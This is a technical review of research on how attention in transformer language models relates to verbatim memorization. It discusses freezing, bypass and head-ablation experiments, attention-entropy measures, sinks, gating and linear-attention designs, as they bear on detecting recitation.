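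When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention heads memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% of the fully trainable model's result. When it appeared once in every 50,000, neither partly frozen model could memorize it. A model can therefore memorize new text without any change to its attention heads' weights, if the text appears often enough.

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization requires changes to the feed-forward networks. Their comparison somewhat favors those networks, which contain 35% of the model's weights, while the attention heads contain only 17%. Dong's comparison accounts for this difference by measuring bits stored per trainable parameter. Among small transformers trained on 262,144 random key-value pairs, a model with frozen feed-forward networks stored 1.13 bits per trainable parameter, and one with frozen query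 and key weights stored 2.25. The fully trainable model stored the most, at 2.98.

A frozen head's attention rows can still change. Training the feed-forward networks alters the vectors that reach later heads, which could then attend more sharply to a cue in the memorized passage. Only the rows in the first layer are certain to stay the same.

Another of Dong's models rules out this possibility, because its attention weights are random, fixed and identical for every input, so they can't be sharper on memorized inputs than on others. It still memorized 67% of the pairs, compared with 100% for the standard model and 19% for the one with frozen feed-forward networks. However, these pairs are much simpler than passages of text, and the same model retrieved values from its context with only 11% accuracy and was much worse at predicting ordinary text. Reciting a long passage might therefore require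 attention that responds to the input, even though recalling an association doesn't.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* used longer sequences of 100 random bits each. A one-layer model learned one set of sequences and then another, after which it had forgotten the first. When the researchers restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, the model predicted the first set better than chance, so attention trained on one set was at least partly usable for another.

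The attention maps in these models suggest why. Each head attended to particular positions, which appeared as vertical bands in similar places for different sequences. Such a head can pass on enough information to identify a sequence without an attention pattern specific to that sequence, so its attention row wouldn't reveal recitation.

The models needed some attention, since those with attention weights set to zero throughout training failed to learn the sequences. The paper calls this condition "homogenized attention", which may mean that the heads attended equally to all positions rather than to none. In either case, the heads could not convey the order of the bits, which is needed to identify a random sequence.

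### Bypassing attention in one layer

Menta and colleagues tested six Pythia and GPT-Neo models that had memorized text in ordinary training. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time, keeping that layer's normalization and feed-forward network in place. They then measured the models' recitation and their performance on five benchmarks.

Menta and colleagues found that bypassing attention in a late layer reduced recitation and largely preserved general performance, while bypassing it in an early layer damaged the models' general abilities. They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization and that the earlier layers are crucial for generalization and reasoning.

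The contrast between early and late layers is useful, but benchmark scores are a weak control for general damage. As with pruning, slight damage to every prediction is enough to break exact recitation. If a bypass gave each prediction an independent 3% chance of going wrong, the model would lose about 3% of its correct answers on a benchmark of single-word answers but fail on 62% of the 32-token passages it used to recite.

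Large logit margins should protect memorized text from small disturbances. If a late-layer bypass disrupted recitation more often than it changed the model's confident predictions on new text, that would be good evidence that recitation depends on those layers.

A model may also fail to recite a passage that it still stores. Huang and colleagues examined methods that train GPT-Neo 125M to forget memorized text. After two of these methods, the model still recited 22% of passages in full from their original prefixes. The researchers could extract 56% by trying about 1,000 altered prefixes per passage. Bypassing attention might likewise make a particular prefix less effective without removing the stored text.

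The bypass replaces the layer's attention weights with an identity matrix, so every token attends only to itself. Each row then has zero entropy and counts as saturated. Recitation fell even though attention in that layer was as sharp as possible, presumably because the heads no longer brought in information from other tokens. A detector that used only entropy or saturation would have wrongly indicated an increase in recitation.

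### Removing single heads in six model families

In their 2026 comparison of model families, Chen and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from 18 models. These came from the Pythia, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder families and three generations of OLMo. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, had the model generate the memorized passage again, and scored the head by how many tokens changed. (The printed formula counts the tokens that stayed the same, but the discussion treats a high score as a large change.)

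Removing one head from the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo1 model changed about 15% of the recited tokens on average. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing one head changed about 5%. Larger models have more heads, so each one tends to matter less.

Chen and colleagues then compared the most important 20% of heads for different passages and for different kinds of text. They measured overlap as the number of heads two sets share divided by the number in either set. Random sets would overlap by about 11%.

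| Model | Overlap between passages of the same kind | Overlap between kinds of text | Heads in the top 20% for every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 70% | 17% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0.00% |
| OLMo2 1B | 58% | 52% | 4.69% |
| OLMo3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.37% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0.00% |

In Pythia 12B, the heads that matter for reciting one kind of text are hardly more likely than chance to matter for another. In Pythia 2.8B, one of the 1,024 heads was in the top 20% for every kind of text. This is consistent with most of the important heads processing particular kinds of text, such as code or legal writing, rather than contributing to recitation in general.

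The high overlap between passages of the same kind may partly be an artefact of tied scores. A 32-token continuation allows only 33 possible scores, so many heads must tie. If removing most heads changes nothing, the top 20% will include many with a score of zero, and any fixed rule for breaking ties will select the same ones for every passage. Ties would affect the overlap between kinds of text less if Chen and colleagues calculated it from average scores.

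Chen and colleagues suggest that the few heads shared across all kinds of text may be related to memorization itself. But they removed heads only while the models were reciting, so the same heads might be just as important for writing new text. The layer profiles have the same limitation. In all the Pythia models, importance declined from the early layers to the late ones. The OLMo generations had profiles similar to one another but different from Pythia's, and in OLMo1 importance rose again in the middle layers. StarCoder's profile was irregular.

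If early heads matter for all text, the Pythia profile is compatible with Menta and colleagues' conclusion that the late layers are responsible for memorization, though the two seem to conflict. Removing early heads would then disrupt recitation the most, while bypassing the late layers could disrupt it with less effect on other text. Dentan and colleagues propose instead that different layers handle guessed and recalled text. Chen and colleagues' experiment could test this if it separated the two kinds of text.

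Another of their tests did include unmemorized text. After they added random noise to the first layer's output, the attention heads' activity moved back towards normal in later layers, but less for memorized sequences. They interpret this as a sign that memorization relies on specific components. Much of the memorized text is code, so the type of text could also explain the difference. The result also contrasts with Stoehr and colleagues' finding that replacing one prefix token changes memorized continuations less than others, although a model's internal activity can change without affecting its output.

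### Changing only how concentrated attention is

None of these interventions isolates the effect of attention concentration. Removing a head discards everything it contributes, bypassing a layer cuts off information from other tokens, and freezing weights still lets the attention rows change. A direct test would make attention flatter or sharper while leaving the rest of the computation as intact as possible.

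The closest existing experiment is in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which divided the attention scores in every head by a temperature τ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 reduces the differences between scores, so attention spreads more evenly across tokens. In a model fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors, raising the temperature increased prediction loss much more on words that carried facts than on function words such as "the" and "is".

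Zare Zade and colleagues conclude that recalling facts depends more on precise attention than predicting function words does. But function words are easier to predict from grammar alone, so the same difference might appear in text the model never memorized. Raising the temperature also takes weight away from attention sinks, which can make a nearly inactive head much more active.

To avoid this, a researcher could apply the temperature only to the positions outside the sink. With sink mass s and rescaled non-sink weights bⱼ, the new weight on position j would be

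a′ⱼ = (1 − s) bⱼ^(1/τ) / Σₖ bₖ^(1/τ)

The table shows what happens to a row over 50 positions when τ is 2.

| Row | Weight on sink | Weight on cue | Total weight on 48 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary temperature | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Temperature with the sink held fixed | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With the ordinary method, the cue keeps almost the same weight, but the total weight outside the sink triples, so any loss of recitation could come from the irrelevant tokens that the head now adds to its output. Holding the sink fixed keeps that total at 0.20 and changes only its distribution. Flattening one layer can still alter the sinks in later layers, so the researcher would need to record the original sink mass for every row and impose it during the test.

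The test also needs new text that is as predictable to the model as the memorized passages. The researcher could have the model continue unseen prefixes and select continuations with similar logit margins. The researcher would then raise the temperature in small steps and track the probability of each original token, which is more informative than checking whether all 32 tokens remain correct. If recitation depends specifically on sharp attention, these probabilities should fall faster on the memorized passages than on the new text. If they fall equally fast on both, sharp attention may help the model make confident predictions of any kind.

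A further control would add random noise to the heads' outputs, scaled to change them as much as the flattening does. If the noise disrupted recitation just as badly, the loss of concentration would not be the specific cause. Temperatures below 1 would test whether sharper attention helps a model complete passages it can almost recite.

Researchers have already changed attention directly in image generators. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a method for reducing attention to the prompt tokens that trigger copies of training images, but finds no fixed rule for which tokens to target. The direction of the entropy difference can also vary. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) reports higher attention entropy for memorized prompts, because attention on other prompts gradually settles on the beginning token.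 Flattening attention in those models could make ordinary prompts look more like memorized ones, which is another reason to control sink mass separately.

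## Stability across heads, layers, prompt lengths and architectures

A detector based on attention would need a signal that appears in similar places across models and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. So far, researchers have found signals in very different places.

| Study | What it measured | Where the signal appeared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Attention entropy and saturation | Average over all heads | GPT-2-XL, Pythia-2.8B |
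| Stoehr and colleagues | Attention to rare tokens | Head 2 in layer 1 | GPT-Neo 125M |
| Dentan and colleagues | Attention maps pooled within layers | Early layers for guessed text, last layers for recalled text | Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B |
| *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* | Effect of replacing internal states | Mostly middle layers; also attention in layers 1 and 4 | Pythia, mainly 160M |
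| Menta and colleagues | Recitation after bypassing attention | Late layers | Pythia, GPT-Neo |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Recitation after removing one head | Early layers in Pythia, other patterns elsewhere | Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder, OLMo |
| Álvarez Lucendo | Attention to planted cues | First layer | Small GPT-2-style models |
| Zaree and colleagues | Divergence from uniform attention on members | All layers, most clearly the later ones | OPT-6.7B |
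| Makhija and colleagues | Mixed internal features on members | Middle layers | Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B |

Most of these results could be true of the same model, because the methods detect different things. For example, if an early head passed on a rare word and the last layers filled in text from neighbouring tokens, a researcher measuring attention to rare tokens would find the early head, while a classifier might perform best using the last layers.

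### What averages hide

Averages can also hide changes in individual heads. Suppose head A spreads its attention evenly over eight tokens on new text but puts it all on one token when the model recites. Its entropy falls from 2.08 to 0. Head B does the opposite, perhaps because it shifts its attention from an attention sink to the context. Both heads' entropies have changed by the maximum possible over eight tokens, but their mean entropy stays at 1.04 and their saturation rate at 50%.

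The published figures for GPT-2-XL don't show how the change in entropy is distributed across heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that entropy summed over all 1,200 heads was 26.69 nats lower on memorized text. Every head's entropy could have fallen by 0.022 nats, or 27 heads could have fallen by about one nat each while the others didn't change. It's also possible that 600 heads fell by 0.50 nats and the other 600 rose by about 0.46. Only the second case would give a detector a small set of heads to monitor, and distinguishing between the cases would require the difference for each head.

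A simple mean across heads also gives inactive heads the same weight as active ones. Fu and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B, some heads consistently contributed a lot to the output while many others contributed very little. In the models they trained themselves, this imbalance grew during training before levelling off. If recitation mainly affects the active heads, the mean will understate the change in them.

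The order of averaging also affects the measured entropy. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro calculate each head's entropy and then average the results, whereas *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer and then calculates a single entropy. Here are both methods applied to two heads that attend to the same two tokens.

| | New text | Recited text |
|---|---|---|
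| Head A's weights | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Head B's weights | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.90 |
| Mean of the two entropies | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Entropy of the averaged weights | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Attention is sharper on the recited text by the first method and more diffuse by the second. The entropy of the averaged weights equals the heads' mean entropy plus the average divergence of each head from the averaged row, so it also rises when heads disagree. This could matter for recitation because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found more agreement across heads on memorized text, which would lower the entropy of the averaged weights even if no single head became sharper.

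Results from one layer may not carry over to another. Stoehr and colleagues note that the heads in other layers of GPT-Neo 125M have entirely different attention patterns from those in layer 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* used attention entropy to weight tokens when training a reasoning model. Using entropy from layer 8, 20 or 31 improved the average score by a similar amount, but the gains came on different benchmarks. The paper suggests checking whether different layers pick out the same low-entropy tokens. The same check on recited passages would show whether a detector could use any layer or would need a specific one.

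### Entropy and the length of the text

The maximum entropy of an attention row over n visible positions is log n, which is 3.5 nats for 32 positions and 4.9 for 128. Researchers therefore sometimes divide the entropy by log n to get a normalized entropy between 0 and 1. Another option is top-k entropy, the entropy of the k largest weights after rescaling them to sum to one.

These measures can differ on which of two texts has sharper attention. For example, a head might always put half its weight on one token and spread the rest evenly. A researcher might then compare an attention row with 32 visible positions from a recited text to one with 128 from a new text.

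| Measure | Recited text, 32 positions | New text, 128 positions | Sharper by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.41 | 3.12 | Recited text |
| Normalized entropy | 0.70 | 0.64 | New text |
| Top-5 entropy | 0.51 | 0.18 | New text |
| Largest weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

Normalization reverses the result, although the head follows the same rule in both texts.

The right correction for length depends on how a head responds to longer text. If a head always splits its attention evenly between two tokens, its entropy is 0.69 at any length, and dividing by log n makes it look sharper as the text grows. If it always attends evenly to a quarter of the visible positions, its entropy rises from 2.08 at 32 positions to 3.47 at 128. Dividing by log n only reduces this effect, since normalized entropy still rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Subtracting the entropy from log n removes it, and the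 result, which is the divergence from a uniform row, is 1.39 at both lengths.

Rizwan and colleagues trained transformers of about a million parameters on 96-token sequences and tested them on sequences of up to 768 tokens. In the standard softmax model, mean entropy was 1.63 nats at 96 tokens, 2.33 at 192, 3.02 at 384 and 3.76 at 768. Each doubling added about 0.7 nats, close to log 2.

The highest possible average entropy over these rows (excluding the first) rose from 3.64 to 5.66 nats. Measured entropy therefore rose from 45% to 66% of the maximum, while its distance below the maximum barely changed, from 2.0 to 1.9 nats. In this model, subtracting the maximum from the measured entropy would remove most of the effect of length, but dividing by the maximum would not. Only the shortest sequences matched the training length, so the pattern may differ in a model trained on long texts.

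Sink mass is also hard to compare across sequence lengths. It fell from 0.316 to 0.126 as the sequences grew, but an even split of attention would also give the first token far less weight in a longer text. Measured against that even split, the sink became stronger, rising from about 30 times an even share to 97 times.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also tests a version of entropy that uses only the first 256 positions. This keeps the maximum entropy constant, but late in a long text it would leave out the neighbouring tokens that Dentan and colleagues link to recall. Comparing rows with the same number of visible positions also keeps the maximum constant, without leaving out those tokens.

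### Prompt length and the memorized set

Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models recite more when they have more context, so a longer prefix also changes which sequences count as memorized. In Cooper and colleagues' more recent test of OLMo 2 32B, fewer sequences counted as memorized when the continuation was longer, because the model had more chances to make a mistake.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro lengthened the prefix and continuation together, and these changes have partly opposite effects on how many sequences count as memorized. GPT-2-XL had 5,590 memorized sequences at 16 tokens, 5,540 at 32 and 4,800 at 50. These sets may contain different kinds of text, because a short continuation is easier to guess. Any difference in attention entropy between them could come from the text, the number of visible positions or the amount of context available for recall.

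Their pruning results also varied with length, but differently across models. The table shows the share of memorized sequences that each model still recited after pruning for WikiText.

| Model | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 5.6% | 8.5% | 23.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 23.6% | 14.4% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 21.1% | 17.5% | 21.0% |

In GPT-2-XL, recitation survived pruning more often with longer prefixes, even though the continuations were longer too. This could mean that extra context compensates for missing heads. The Pythia models show no such trend, and their results are harder to interpret. Each Pythia set starts with exactly 20,000 memorized sequences, but the public list of these sequences was compiled using only the 32-token test. The paper doesn't explain how the sets for the other two lengths were chosen.

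To isolate the effect of context length, a researcher could select passages that a model recites from both a short and a long prefix, then measure attention over the same continuation each time. The predicted tokens would be identical, and only the amount of earlier context would change.

### How newer attention designs change the measures

Local attention, also called sliding-window attention, lets each token attend only to the most recent w positions, so entropy cannot exceed log w. With a 128-token window, the maximum is 4.9 nats however long the text is, compared with 8.3 for a full row over 4,096 positions. Saturation is also easier, since one score has to exceed equal competitors by about 7.8 instead of 11.3. Once a text is longer than the window, its first token can no longer serve as a sink, and a rare word early in the prefix can no longer serve as a direct cue.

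GPT-Neo alternates between layers with global attention and layers with local attention, which covers only a window of recent tokens. This would affect Stoehr and colleagues' 100-token passages only if the window were shorter than 100 tokens. In texts much longer than the window, an average over all layers would combine rows with very different maximum entropies.

Some models instead have a learned sink, a trained constant in the softmax denominator that takes up weight without contributing to the output. The weights on the actual tokens then sum to 1 − s, where s is the sink's share. An inactive head might put 0.97 of its weight on the sink and spread the rest evenly over 50 tokens. If the sink is an ordinary token, the row is saturated and has an entropy of 0.25. If the sink is learned, the largest weight on any token is 0.0006, so the row isn't saturated, although the head does the same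 thing in both cases.

Entropy depends on how the researcher treats the missing weight. Applying the usual formula to the 50 token weights gives 0.22, which makes the head's attention look very concentrated. Rescaling the weights to sum to one first gives 3.91, which correctly shows that the head doesn't favour any of the 50 tokens.

Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 can suppress that output without an attention sink, whether the attention row is saturated or diffuse. Reports of entropy and saturation should therefore include the gate's value.

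Fu and colleagues show that 1 − s has the same role in models with ordinary or learned sinks as the gate has in gated models. The sink correction that weights each row by 1 − s can therefore be extended to gated models by using the gate as the weight. For gated models that still have some sink mass, the weight would be the gate multiplied by 1 − s.

Linear attention poses a more basic problem because it has no attention rows. A linear layer stores earlier tokens in a matrix of fixed size, which it updates at each step. In the simplified version that Rizwan and colleagues tested, the update is

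Sₜ = Diag(aₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

where kₜ and vₜ are the key and value vectors and aₜ controls how quickly each part of the matrix fades. Expanding this equation gives a coefficient for each earlier token's contribution to the output. However, these coefficients can be negative and needn't sum to one, so they have no Shannon entropy, and a threshold of 0.95 has no clear meaning for them.

Hybrid models combine linear layers with a few softmax layers. Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI, has 69 linear layers and 24 layers with gated softmax attention. Its average attention entropy would therefore describe only about a quarter of its layers. If recitation depended on the linear layers, there could be no sign of it in the average.

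### Measured differences between designs

Rizwan and colleagues measured three of these designs in models of the same width and depth.

| Design | Softmax layers | Entropy at 96 tokens | Entropy at 768 tokens | Sink mass at 96 tokens | Sink mass at 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 8 of 8 | 1.63 | 3.76 | 0.316 | 0.126 |
| Gated softmax | 8 of 8 | 1.40 | 3.39 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
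| Hybrid | 2 of 8 | 2.25 | 4.26 | 0.183 | 0.075 |

The differences in entropy between designs are much larger than those between memorized and non-memorized text in GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B, so a fixed entropy threshold for recitation would probably not work across designs. But the table is weak evidence about the effect of each design. The hybrid never learned the retrieval task, and its figures come from only two layers. The gated model's gates stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the much larger model that Qiu and colleagues trained.

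Sink mass also varied widely between training runs. Three standard models that differed only in random seed had values of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. The training objective mattered more than the design. Average sink mass fell from 0.316 to 0.049 when the loss covered only the final answer instead of every token. A difference between GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B could therefore come from their training rather than their architecture.

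Sink mass may also depend on how predictable the text is. In a trial with one seed per setting, the standard model had a sink mass of 0.095 when 15% of the filler tokens were random and 0.438 when half were. If large models also put less attention on sinks in predictable text, sink mass could be lower on memorized passages whether or not the model is reciting.

### Which models researchers have tested

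Measurements of attention on text that a model can recite come mainly from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia, none of which has gated attention, learned sinks or linear attention layers. Chen and colleagues also studied OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and OLMo, but they tested the effect of removing heads instead of measuring attention concentration. The results for OPT and Llama mostly concern membership, meaning whether a text was in the training data.

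Many newer open models do not use standard softmax attention. Fu and colleagues list Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen2 and Qwen3 as using it, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 as using learned sinks, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as using gates. The studies in the first table did not measure recitation in any of the models with learned sinks or gates, or in Kimi K3, so applying their thresholds to these models would be guesswork.

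Both Stoehr and colleagues and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that their results may not apply to instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. One difficulty is the chat template, the special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Wong and colleagues found that two template tokens, along with the start token, acted as sinks in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Adding a template could therefore change entropy and saturation even if the model recites the same passage.

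Further training can also change the sinks. The secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues describe were weak or absent in small Qwen2 models but clearer in the versions trained further on mathematics.

A fair test would compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version on passages both can recite, with and without the chat template. Using the same tokens in each comparison would separate the effect of the template from that of the extra training. The test would also need to check that the tuned model continues the passage, because it may reply to the prefix or refuse.
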